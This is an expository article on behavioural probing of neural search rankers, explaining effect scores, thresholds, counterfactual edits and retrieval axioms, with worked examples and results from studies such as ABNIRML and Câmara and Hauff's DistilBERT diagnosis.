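# Behavioural probing of neural ranking models: explaining what a search model has learned by changing its inputs

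## Neural rankers and why their behaviour needs explaining

A search engine returns texts in order of their estimated relevance to a query, and its ranking model determines that order. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) treats web search as the most familiar case of text ranking, a task that also occurs in question answering, news recommendation and the filtering of message streams. Since about 2019, the strongest ranking models have been neural networks that learn from examples of queries and relevant texts. Google announced in October 2019 that it was applying BERT, one of these networks, to its search ranking, and Microsoft reported a month later that Bing had used similar models since April.

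These neural ranking models (rankers) order documents well, but nobody can look at their parameters and see why one document comes above another. Researchers can use behavioural probing to investigate why, treating the ranker as a black box and working only with its inputs and outputs. They change one property of a query or document, hold the rest as constant as possible, and record how the ranker's score or ordering changes.

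The opacity may not bother someone who just wants a good answer, but it matters more to the people who build and audit search systems. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) point out in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* that it makes failures harder to diagnose and the model harder to improve on purpose. Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022) add in *Explainable Information Retrieval* that large rankers can learn shortcuts from their training data and so rank documents correctly for the wrong reasons.

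### Scoring, retrieving and reordering

A ranker is usually written as a function R(q, d) that takes a query q and a document d, both plain text, and returns a real number, the score. The system scores each candidate document and sorts the documents from highest score to lowest. Users see only the order, so two rankers can produce the same list even if one gives scores between 0 and 1 and the other between −12 and 9.

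Guo, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Look into Neural Ranking Models for Information Retrieval*, split the function into parts:

$$R(q, d) = g(\psi(q), \phi(d), \eta(q, d))$$

Here ψ extracts features from the query alone, φ from the document alone and η from the two together, while g turns all of these into a score. In older machine-learned rankers, people designed the features by hand, such as document length or the number of matching words, and training fitted only g. In a neural ranker, training usually fits all four functions, so people neither choose the features nor have a list of them.

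Running a large network over millions of documents for every query would take far too long. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement that nearly all large systems use instead. A fast retriever picks several hundred or a few thousand candidates from the whole collection, and a slower reranker scores only those, so it cannot return a document that the retriever missed. In the code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a retriever fetches 100 passages and a neural reranker cuts them to ten.

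Research in this field often uses two collections. MS MARCO supplies most of the training data. It has about 809,000 questions from a search log and 8.8 million short passages, and almost every question has fewer than three passages marked relevant. The TREC Deep Learning track supplies test queries over the same passages with far more thorough judgements. Its 2019 edition has 43 queries, with an average of 215 graded passages each.

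### BM25, a ranker with a readable formula

BM25 is the standard non-neural ranker and still a common first-stage retriever. It adds up a contribution from each query word t that occurs in the document:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q \cap d} \text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f_t\,(k_1+1)}{f_t + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

The term frequency f_t is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |d| is the document's length, and avgdl is the average document length in the collection. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is log((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) for a word found in n of the N documents. The constant k₁ is usually between 1.2 and 2.0, and b is usually between 0.5 and 0.8.

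Anyone can work out how BM25 behaves from its formula, without running it. With k₁ = 1.2, b = 0.75 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word gives the fraction a value of 1, two give 1.375 and ten give 1.96. The value stays below 2.2 however often the word is repeated. In a document of twice the average length, a single occurrence gives 0.71. Rare words count for more. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a word found in 880 of them has an IDF of about 9.2 (with natural logarithms), against 2.2 for a word found in 880,000. The formula ignores word order, so shuffling a document's words leaves its score unchanged, and a synonym of a query word adds nothing to the score.

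### Four kinds of neural ranker

A **cross-encoder** processes the query and document together as one sequence, so each query word can affect the internal representation of each document word, and vice versa. *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) introduced this approach with BERT and beat the previous best result on MS MARCO by a relative 27 per cent. *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval* (2019) describes the steps. The system trims the query to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the whole input to 512, runs BERT, and takes the vector that BERT computes for a special token at the front. A single added layer converts that vector into a probability that the passage is relevant. The system scores each passage separately and sorts the passages by probability.

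A **dense retriever** encodes the query and the document separately, each as one vector of typically 768 numbers, and scores the pair by the dot product or cosine similarity of the two vectors. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, this design has no η, and g is a fixed, simple comparison. It matches the query and document in less detail, but it is faster because the system can compute all the document vectors in advance.

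*ColBERT* (2020) sits between the two. It keeps one vector per token, finds the most similar document token for each query token, and adds up those similarities. A reader can therefore see which document word each query word matched. But BERT still produces the vectors, so Anand and colleagues count only the matching step as explainable.

An **LLM reranker** is a large language model prompted or fine-tuned to reorder a short list of documents. It can judge documents one at a time, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes, compare them in pairs, or read the whole list and output a new order. The whole-list method may not produce any scores. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) is the best-known early test of this method.

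Newer designs combine features of these types. *Lychee-Reranker* (2026), for instance, uses an encoder to prepare reusable passage representations, as a dense retriever does, and a decoder to compare them closely with the query. None of these rankers has anything like k₁ or b that a person could inspect. Even the three cross-encoders that Vast and colleagues studied, which are small by present standards, have between 33 million and 340 million parameters.

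### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

A benchmark score might seem to settle what a ranker is good at. Suppose the query is "how long do tulips last in a vase" and there are three candidate passages:

- A: "Cut tulips last five to seven days in a vase."
- B: a shop's advertisement that repeats "tulips" and "vase" six times and never answers the question.
- C: "Most spring flowers keep for about a week in clean water once cut."

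| Position | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | C | B |

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR), a common accuracy measure, is one divided by the position of the first relevant document, averaged over queries. Both rankers get a perfect 1. If the assessors marked only A as relevant, as is typical of MS MARCO, measures computed over the whole list also give them equal scores. Yet Ranker 1 put the repetitive advertisement above a passage that nearly answers the question, and Ranker 2 did the reverse.

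Even the agreement on A is hard to interpret. Passage A contains the query words and also answers the question, so either feature could have put it first. Telling them apart requires a comparison in which only one of the two features varies. A larger benchmark of the same kind would not help much, because the two features tend to occur together in ordinary relevant documents.

*ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2022), the most extensive set of behavioural probes from the BERT period, contains a real example of this. Two of the rankers it tested had the same MRR, 0.809, on the TREC 2019 queries. One was VBERT, a plain BERT cross-encoder. The other was EPIC, a faster BERT-based model that encodes query and document separately as long lists of word weights. One probe made 9,259 comparisons between a passage and a copy of it without punctuation or stopwords (very common words such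 as "the" and "of"). Each comparison counted as +1 if the ranker scored the stripped copy clearly higher, −1 if it scored the original clearly higher, and 0 if the difference was too small to matter. VBERT averaged +0.18 and EPIC −0.78. EPIC scored the intact text higher in the great majority of cases, while VBERT slightly favoured the stripped text, a difference that could not be seen from their MRR.

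VBERT's slight tendency to score stripped text higher is best read as a fact about one trained copy on one set of passages. When MacAvaney and colleagues trained five copies of VBERT that differed only in their random starting conditions, results from this same probe ranged from −0.33 to +0.31. On a second collection, ANTIQUE, the probe gave −0.25 for VBERT and again −0.78 for EPIC, so the gap between the two rankers remained but VBERT's tendency did not. This variation makes it harder to explain "BERT rankers" in general and is a reason to test the particular model one intends to use.

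### Three questions about what a ranker has learned

"What has the model learned?" can mean at least three things:

- Which properties of the text change the ranker's output?
- What information do its activations contain? (Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output.)
- Which internal steps produce the score?

Behavioural probes directly test whether a property such as term frequency changes a ranker's output. For term frequency, a researcher can give the ranker two documents of equal length, one with more occurrences of the query word, and compare the scores. The comparison may come from a retrieval axiom, a formal rule about which of two documents a good ranker should score higher, but it doesn't have to. Whether the ranker *ought* to respond to the property is a separate question, and MacAvaney and colleagues say explicitly that they want to describe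 rankers, not grade them.

To find out whether the activations contain term frequency, a researcher would train a probing classifier. Belinkov (2021) describes the general method in *Probing Classifiers*. The original model f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is its internal representation of x at layer l. A second, usually small model g learns to predict some property z from f_l(x). If g predicts well, the representation contains information about z, but f may not use it. Belinkov cites an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Classifiers could still learn to recover the property from the models' representations. Recent work on language models also distinguishes between containing information and using it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction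 well established, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions information "left over" from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

The caution applies to rankers too. Vast and colleagues probed LLM rerankers and report that the activations contained the number of query words a passage covers but did not seem to contain BM25 scores, at least not in a form a linear model could recover. This result alone does not establish that covering one more query word would move a passage up the list, or that these rerankers order passages differently from BM25.

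Answering the question about internal steps requires interventions inside the network, because different computations can produce the same behaviour. One such intervention, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) applies it to this example. Vast and colleagues found a hint that computations differ among their three cross-encoders. The smallest, MiniLM, seemed to build its predictions from signs that a passage was *not* relevant, and the other two from signs that it was.

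### Two meanings of "probe", and explanations of a single ranking

Researchers use "probe" both for the classifier that Belinkov describes and for the controlled comparison of inputs. Anand and colleagues discuss the two under one heading. In their summary table they list the MacAvaney study under "embeddings" (internal representations), although it used only the rankers' scores; in their text they correctly describe it as a behavioural-probing setup. A probing classifier requires the model's activations and shows what someone could extract from them, whereas a behavioural probe works even on a ranker behind a commercial interface and shows what affects the result.

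Explanations of a single ranking are easier to confuse with behavioural probes, since many of them also treat the ranker as a black box and alter its input. Anand and colleagues describe EXS, a search system that explains its results with a technique called LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, collects the model's response to each, and fits a simple model, usually linear, that imitates those responses for inputs close to the original. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation of which words raised the document's score and which lowered it. The developers of EXS did not measure how closely the simple model matched the ranker, and Anand and colleagues advise caution with such explanations unless someone has tested the method rigorously.

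Even a faithful explanation of this kind covers only one query. It might establish that "vase" raised the shop's advertisement in the ranking in the tulip example. To find out whether repeating a query word generally raises a document's rank, a researcher has to choose that property beforehand and vary it in the same way across many queries.

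## Turning a question about a ranker into a measurable comparison

The question "Does this ranker prefer short passages?" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which passages to compare, how much higher a score must be to count as a preference, or how to combine thousands of comparisons into one number. ABNIRML, a set of probes by MacAvaney and colleagues, defines all three.

### Probe pairs and the effect score

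A probe is a collection S of triples ⟨q, d₁, d₂⟩, each containing a query and two documents that differ mainly in the property under test. For the query "how long do tulips last in a vase", d₁ could be "Cut tulips last five to seven days in a vase" and d₂ "Cut flowers last five to seven days in a vase". The two documents have the same length, but only d₁ contains the query word "tulips".

The ranker scores both documents, and an effect function reduces the difference to one of three values:

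$$\text{eff}(q,d_1,d_2)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)>\delta\\-1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)<-\delta\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold δ is the smallest difference worth counting. The effect score s is the average over all the pairs:

$$s=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\langle q,d_1,d_2\rangle\in S}\text{eff}(q,d_1,d_2)$$

Clinical statisticians use almost the same calculation. In *Generalized pairwise comparisons of prioritized outcomes are a powerful and patient-centric analysis*, Deltuvaite-Thomas, De Backer and colleagues (2023) compare each treated patient with each untreated one and score the pair +1, −1 or 0, with a threshold for differences too small to matter to a patient. They call the average the net benefit and read it as a net probability. We can read s the same way. If s = 0.2, a randomly chosen pair is 20 percentage points more likely to favour d₁ than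 d₂. This does not imply that the ranker prefers d₁ in 20 per cent of pairs or scores it 20 per cent higher.

The sign of s depends on which document the researcher labels d₁, and the convention can change within one paper. MacAvaney and colleagues label the original d₁ when they introduce word shuffling, but in their results for edited documents, a positive score means the ranker preferred the edited copy. The +0.18 for VBERT and −0.78 for EPIC in the previous section follow this second convention.

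Most of ABNIRML's probes are directional, meaning that one document in each pair has an attribute the other lacks. Paraphrases have no such direction. If d₁ and d₂ are paraphrases, their order is arbitrary, and swapping them reverses the sign of the result, so the average means nothing. The 2020 preprint of ABNIRML ruled out paraphrase as a test for this reason. The published version added symmetric probes, which count a pair as 1 if the ranker's scores for the two documents differ by more than δ in either direction and 0 otherwise. The result of a symmetric probe is therefore the share of pairs that differ by more than δ, which lies between 0 and 1, while the result of a directional probe lies between −1 and +1.

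### Setting the threshold

Rankers score on different scales, so MacAvaney and colleagues chose δ separately for each one. They had the ranker reorder the candidate passages for the TREC 2019 queries and set δ to the median gap between neighbouring scores in the top ten for each query. A score change larger than δ would move a document past its neighbour about half the time, at least near the top of the list.

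Here is an invented example. Suppose the nine gaps, sorted by size, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The fifth is the median, so δ = 0.4. A probe with five pairs then gives these results:

| Pair | Score of d₁ minus score of d₂ | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1.1 | +1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0 |

The effects add up to 1, and dividing by five gives s = 0.2.

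The value of s depends on the threshold δ. At δ = 0.15, the third pair counts as a preference and s rises to 0.4. At δ = 0.55, the second pair becomes neutral and s falls to 0. At δ = 0.7, only the first pair still counts and s is back at 0.2. These jumps are much larger than a real probe would show, because each pair makes up a fifth of the total in this example.

MacAvaney and colleagues checked how much the choice of δ matters by rerunning all their probes with δ at different percentiles of the top-ten gaps. At low percentiles, where tiny differences count, the scores and the order of the rankers were sometimes unstable. On the paraphrase probe, this happened with BM25 and with DocT5Query, which applies BM25 to documents expanded with machine-generated queries. By the 50th percentile, the value they used, the order of the rankers had generally settled, as had most of the scores, though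 some kept changing as δ grew. At very high thresholds, almost every pair became neutral. Deltuvaite-Thomas and colleagues found the same problem in simulated trials with 23 patients per group, where large thresholds left too few wins and losses to detect a treatment effect.

MacAvaney and colleagues take their test as support for the median. Because of the drift, the test supports a claim such as "EPIC reacts more strongly than VBERT" better than it supports any exact value of s.

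They also chose one δ per ranker rather than one per query. A threshold for each query would need a ranked list for that query, and some of their text pairs come from datasets with no document collection to rank. However, a gap typical of TREC 2019 may not be typical elsewhere. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) gives some evidence that thresholds can vary between test sets, although it studies a different kind of threshold, the score above which a passage counts as relevant. For RankLLaMA-13B, a reranker built on a large language model, the best cut-off by one measure was around 5 on the TREC 2022 queries and shifted on another test set. Anyone probing a ranker on a new collection would benefit from recomputing δ there and reporting s at several thresholds.

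### Indifference and opposing preferences

Two rankers can both score 0 on a probe of 1,000 pairs for different reasons. One might treat every pair as neutral, while the other clearly prefers d₁ in 500 pairs and d₂ in the other 500. The second ranker might favour long passages for "how" questions and short ones for "who" questions, and these preferences would cancel out in the average.

MacAvaney and colleagues point out that only the individual effects can distinguish these cases. If p₊ is the share of pairs scored +1 and p₋ is the share scored −1, the directional score is p₊ − p₋, and treating the same pairs as symmetric gives p₊ + p₋. Together, these two scores determine both shares. In the five-pair example, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so p₊ = 0.4 and p₋ = 0.2.

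Even when a paper reports only s, a reader can work out limits on the shares behind it. EPIC's −0.78 on the punctuation and stopword probe means that EPIC scored the intact text clearly higher in between 78 and 89 per cent of pairs. VBERT's +0.18 is much less informative, because VBERT could have scored the stripped text clearly higher in between 18 and 59 per cent of pairs. Reporting all three shares would remove this uncertainty with little effort.

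### Mean difference, t-statistic and change in rank

The effect score discards the size of each difference once it passes δ. A researcher could instead average the raw differences, or divide that average by its standard error to get the paired t-statistic:

$$t=\frac{\bar{d}}{\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference, σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. Applied to the invented example, the three statistics respond quite differently to changes that leave the ranker's preferences alone:

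| Statistic | Original five pairs | The same differences repeated 100 times | Five pairs, all scores multiplied by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect score s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean difference | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Paired t | 0.77 | 8.6 | 0.77 |

The mean depends on the ranker's scale, so comparing raw means across rankers is not meaningful. Dividing the mean by a standard deviation removes the scale, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) does when comparing models that score chatbot responses. The mean is also sensitive to extreme values. If the first difference were +11 instead of +1.1, the mean would rise tenfold, while s would stay at 0.2.

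Changing the units of the scores does not affect the effect score, because δ scales with them, but other changes that preserve the ranking can. Many cross-encoders compute an unbounded score and then convert it to a probability. Raw scores of −1 and 1 become 0.27 and 0.73, whereas 6 and 8 become 0.9975 and 0.9997. The same raw difference of 2 becomes 0.46 in the first case and about 0.002 in the second, so s can depend on which version of the score the researcher uses, even if δ is recomputed.

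The t-statistic, by contrast, indicates whether the mean difference is distinguishable from zero given the noise. It grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so in a large probe it can be large even when the preference is tiny. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives the example of two groups with means of 10 and 12 and standard deviations of 5. Increasing the number of observations per group from three to 300 lowers the p-value from 0.65 to 0.000001.

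ABNIRML uses the t-test only to check significance, alongside the effect score s, and the two sometimes disagree. On a probe of document length with 515,401 pairs, the large version of a T5-based cross-encoder had an s of +0.00, yet the difference in its raw scores was statistically significant. Word Mover's Distance, an older method that compares word vectors, scored +0.91 for preferring one-sentence news summaries to full articles over 17,938 pairs, but the result was not significant. MacAvaney and colleagues do not explain this. A few extreme raw scores could be responsible, since they would inflate the standard error while barely changing s.

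The significance of the length result has a further problem, because an ordinary t-test treats all 515,401 pairs as independent when they come from only 43 queries, or about 12,000 pairs per query. Resampling whole queries would give a more realistic margin of error. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) do something similar for a different test in *Preference Is Not Position*, resampling 699 groups of related queries.

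Some researchers use t as the measure of preference. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, use 250 pairs in every probe, so that sample size cannot explain why one t is larger than another. With n fixed, t is the mean divided by the standard deviation, times a constant. A more extreme t still need not mean that a ranker prefers one document more often. One of their tests paired a document that contained the answer among unrelated sentences with a short document that repeated the name in the query but lacked the answer. ReasonIR-8B scored the document with the answer higher in 20 pairs (8.0 per cent), and Contriever did so in one (0.4 per cent). Yet ReasonIR-8B had the more extreme t, −36.92 against −34.58. With δ = 0 and assuming no ties, the effect score for the answerless document would be 0.84 for ReasonIR-8B and 0.99 for Contriever.

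None of these statistics measures a change in position, which is what a user would notice. To measure that, the researcher has to rank the documents within a full list of candidates, and the result then depends on the other candidates' scores. In the invented example, a document that loses 0.6 points drops three places if the next three documents were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points behind it and the fourth was much further back. It keeps its place if the next document was 1.2 points behind.

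Bian and colleagues show that a ranker can get better at choosing between two passages while placing the correct one much lower in the full ranking, a drop that a test on pairs alone would miss. They used NevIR, a collection of near-identical passage pairs in which a negation decides which passage fits the query. Their baseline, which combined the scores of three retrievers, ranked the correct passage above the other for 52.30 per cent of 2,736 queries. A ranker trained only on such pairs raised this to 56.62 per cent, but the average position of the correct passage fell from 4th to 92nd because the training had taught the ranker nothing about the other candidates.

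For a general description of a ranker, a sensible default is to report s and the three shares, along with a significance test to guard against noise. Someone who wants to know whether a property changes search results should also measure rank.

### Editing a document or comparing existing ones

A ranker normally gives the same text the same score every time. When it scores two documents differently, something in their text caused the difference, but it is uncertain which part. In an intervention, a researcher might replace "tulips" with "flowers" and leave the rest alone, so that any change in score was caused by the replacement. In an observational comparison, the researcher might instead find two existing passages of equal length, one with more occurrences of "tulips". These passages will also differ in wording, quality and perhaps whether they answer the question, and any of these differences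 could affect the score.

Reber and colleagues state the distinction formally for reward models, which score a response y to a prompt x much as a ranker scores a document for a query. The causal effect of an attribute W, such as positive sentiment, is

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))]$$

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the same response with and without the attribute. Sorting existing responses into two groups, those with the attribute and those without, and subtracting one group's average score from the other's estimates something else. If the negative responses in a dataset happen to contain more typing errors, this difference mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of errors. It can be large even for a model that ignores sentiment entirely.

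Matching reduces the problem by comparing only documents that agree on a measured property, such as length. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) accept matching as a way to approximate an intervention, provided that the matched properties cover the common causes that would otherwise distort the comparison. They also prove that a method that only summarises observed data can put the effects of two properties in the wrong order when a common cause is unmeasured. Matching on all the common causes is hard with ordinary passages because topic, style, length and relevance tend to vary together.

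A weakness of editing is that an edit rarely changes only one property. Replacing "tulips" with "flowers" removes a query word, but it also makes the passage more general and so arguably less relevant. Adding a query word also makes the document longer. The researcher knows the causal effect of the edit on the score, but attributing that effect to one property, such as term frequency, is an interpretation.

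Reber and colleagues tested this weakness by adding typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that its first letter changed from vowel to consonant or the reverse. The first letter should not matter to a reward model, but GPT-4o also corrected the errors, so comparing originals with rewrites made an initial vowel appear to lower the score. One review scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after the rewrite, and still −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the vowel. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of errors, correctly gave an effect of zero. Across the dataset, this double rewriting kept the estimate near zero even as the number of errors increased. The correction is only guaranteed to work if the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the property under test.

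Whether edits or matches give more accurate estimates also depends on which effect is being measured. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated texts such as CVs from an explicit causal model in which, for example, gender affects education and work experience. To change a concept, they set its value, updated everything that depends on it, and had a language model generate the text again. The resulting changes in several classifiers' predictions served as the reference. Estimates from language-model edits had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method, where 0 is perfect. Gat and colleagues had found the reverse on restaurant reviews, where people edited the reference texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating human edits, which is different from reproducing the effect of a change in the process that produced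 the text.

These experiments involve classifiers. A ranker study usually has the narrower aim of measuring how the ranker's output depends on the words in a passage, not how the passage would have differed if its author had been different. A small, well-checked edit gives more direct evidence of this than matching does. Matching is still useful where no believable edit exists, and it uses documents that people actually wrote.

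### Describing a preference or grading a ranker

An effect score of +0.5 for short passages measures the ranker's preference, not whether that preference is good. A person checking a fact on a phone may want the summary, while a researcher may want the full article. Grading the ranker requires deciding which document should rank higher and how to treat ties.

The way ties are counted can reverse a comparison between two models. In one experiment, Bian and colleagues had two models score just the two passages in each NevIR pair. BGE, a cross-encoder, scored the correct passage strictly higher for 69.96 per cent of the queries. Qwen3-14B, a language model that graded each passage from 0 to 4, did so for 64.80 per cent. BGE is better by that measure, but Qwen gave both passages the same grade 777 times, and each tie counted as a failure. Qwen scored the wrong passage higher for only about 6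 per cent of the queries, against 30 per cent for BGE.

If the same results are scored as +1, −1 and 0, with δ = 0 and Qwen's 23 missing scores treated as neutral, the effect score is about +0.59 for Qwen and +0.40 for BGE. Counting ties as failures makes sense if the system has to return one passage and has no other way to break a tie. If another ranker can break the tie, a wrong preference does more damage than no preference, so the effect score is the fairer summary.

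## Building pairs from retrieval axioms and matched documents

Retrieval axioms are rules for comparing pairs of documents, and they long predate neural rankers. *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics* (Fang, Tao and Zhai, 2004) set out six of them to explain why some ranking formulas worked better than others. The formulas of the time ignored word order and meaning, so these axioms refer only to word counts, word rarity and document length.

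### Three axioms and a small test

Let c(w, d) be the number of times word w occurs in document d, and |d| the document's length. Three of the six axioms are then:

- **TFC1, term frequency.** For a one-word query q = {w} and |d₁| = |d₂|, if c(w, d₁) > c(w, d₂), then R(q, d₁) > R(q, d₂).
- **TFC2, diminishing returns.** For a one-word query and three documents of equal length, if d₁ contains w at least once, d₂ contains it once more than d₁, and d₃ once more than d₂, then R(q, d₂) − R(q, d₁) > R(q, d₃) − R(q, d₂).
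- **LNC2, length.** For any k > 1, if |d₁| = k|d₂| and c(w, d₁) = k·c(w, d₂) for every word w, then R(q, d₁) ≥ R(q, d₂).

LNC2 covers a document made of k copies of the same text, and is meant to stop a formula from penalising long documents too heavily. Under its counterpart, LNC1, adding a non-query word to a document should not raise its score.

To check TFC1, take the query "tulips" and two passages of nine words:

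- d₁: "Cut tulips last a week if tulips get water"
- d₂: "Cut tulips last a week if they get water"

With k₁ = 1.2 and passages of average length, BM25 gives d₁ a score of 1.375 times the IDF of "tulips" and d₂ a score of 1 times the IDF, so it satisfies the axiom. A third occurrence would bring the multiplier to 1.571. That is a gain of 0.196 after a gain of 0.375, as TFC2 requires. BM25 also satisfies LNC2. If L is the document's length divided by the average, the multiplier for k copies of a document containing the word f times is

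$$\frac{kf(k_1+1)}{kf+k_1(1-b+bkL)}=\frac{f(k_1+1)}{f+k_1\left(\frac{1-b}{k}+bL\right)}$$

and this grows with k, because (1 − b)/k shrinks.

All of this assumes a positive IDF. In the standard formula, a word found in more than half of all documents has a negative IDF, which makes BM25 violate all three axioms. Fang and colleagues therefore expected BM25 to do worse on wordy queries, and their experiments confirmed it. None of the three formulas they analysed satisfied all six axioms unconditionally. They describe the axioms as necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable formula.

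The tulip pair also shows why it might be reasonable for a neural ranker to break TFC1. A reader would call the two passages equally relevant, because "they" refers to the tulips. BM25 cannot use that fact, but a ranker that can might give both passages the same score.

### Finding real documents that fit the rules

Nobody can do this algebra for a network with millions of parameters. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Diagnosing Neural IR Models* (2019), Rennings, Moraes and Hauff proposed an empirical substitute. They searched a collection for documents that met an axiom's conditions, then counted how often a ranker scored them in the order the axiom requires. They called each set of cases a diagnostic dataset. Building one requires no relevance judgements, so almost any collection of queries and documents will work.

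Their collection, WikiPassageQA, has 4,154 questions about 861 Wikipedia articles, split into passages of six sentences. Rennings and colleagues compared passages from the same article and found no case that met the original conditions of any of their four axioms. One obstacle was that TFC1 assumes a one-word query, while the questions average 9.5 words. Even after they extended TFC1 to longer queries and allowed for differences in passage length, they found only six pairs, because d₁ still had to contain more occurrences of *every* query word.

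They then relaxed that condition too. In the final version, d₁ needs at least as many occurrences of each query word as d₂, and more in total. Since every passage had six sentences, they treated all passages as similar in length. This produced about 3.5 million pairs for TFC1, 1.07 million triples for TFC2 and 42,000 pairs for M-TDC, an axiom that favours rarer query words. For LNC2, they created documents containing two, three or four copies of a passage.

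The table shows the share of test cases that each ranker scored in the required order and its mean average precision (MAP), a measure of ranking accuracy. Query likelihood is an older formula that scores a document by the probability of producing the query by drawing words at random from the document. The last four rows are neural rankers that predate BERT.

| Ranker | MAP | TFC1 | TFC2 | M-TDC | LNC2 |
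| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Query likelihood | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Duet | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| DRMM | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| aNMM | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Guessing would give about 0.50, so all four neural rankers had learned something about term frequency. They usually scored repeated passages lower than the originals. When Rennings and colleagues added repeated passages to the training data, results on LNC2 improved, but no neural ranker got above 0.47.

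Rennings and colleagues expected rankers that follow the axioms to be more accurate. But the correlation between MAP and the average axiom result was 0.44, which is not significant with six rankers. The most accurate ranker, aNMM, did worse than query likelihood on all four axioms. In the master's thesis *Axiomatic Thinking in Neural IR*, Rennings (2019) repeated the analysis on MS MARCO and concluded that the four axioms did not always explain a ranker's accuracy there.

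The BM25 row is the best check on the data. BM25 satisfies TFC1 by construction whenever IDF is positive, so its score of 0.73 cannot mean that it often ignores term frequency. Rennings and colleagues suggest that the loose treatment of length may be responsible, but that cannot explain why BM25 also failed a fifth of the LNC2 cases, which needed no relaxation. Negative IDF is a plausible cause of both results, because they kept stopwords in questions such as "What is the occurrence of granite?", and words like "the" and "of" occur in most passages. BM25's 0.73 is therefore a better baseline than a perfect 1 for judging aNMM's 0.85 on TFC1.

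### An accurate BERT ranker that broke the axioms

Câmara and Hauff (2020), in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, applied the method to DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 66 million parameters. They trained it as a cross-encoder and used the document task of the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track. The web pages in that task average more than 1,000 words, but the ranker received only the first 512 tokens of each. Most of their pairs came from the top 100 pages that query likelihood retrieved for each query. Where an axiom called for equal length, they allowed a difference of up to ten.

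They tested nine axioms. TP concerns how close together the query words are, and the three STMC axioms concern words related in meaning to the query. The last column below covers only cases that included a page marked relevant, and gives the share in which the axiom's order matched human relevance judgements.

| Axiom | What should score higher | Query likelihood | DistilBERT | Human judgements |
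| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFC1 | More occurrences of query words | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| TFC2 | Each extra occurrence adds less | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| M-TDC | Rarer query words | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| LNC1 | Fewer non-query words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LNC2 | Repeated page, at least as high as the original | 1.00 | 0.00 | not applicable |
| TP | Query words closer together | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
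| STMC1 | Other words closer in meaning to the query | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| STMC2 | Exact matches over related words | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| STMC3 | Words related to different query words | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

DistilBERT was nevertheless far more accurate than query likelihood. It scored 0.363 on nDCG, a measure that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list, while query likelihood scored 0.263. Câmara and Hauff round this 38 per cent improvement to 40.

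They conclude that DistilBERT follows none of the nine axioms. This is a little too strong for TFC1, where it put 61 per cent of about 120,000 pairs in the required order. With δ = 0 and no ties, that corresponds to an effect score of +0.22, a weak preference. On most of the other axioms, DistilBERT did no better than guessing.

DistilBERT may rank by something the axioms leave out. Câmara and Hauff split the queries into three groups by how many of each query's words appeared in the relevant page. DistilBERT beat query likelihood in every group, with a clear lead where few of the words appeared, so it must have been using more than exact matches. Yet it scored only 0.50 on STMC1, an axiom about related meaning. Câmara and Hauff suggest that the similarity measure may be at fault, because it gave each word one fixed vector, whereas BERT represents a word differently depending on its context.

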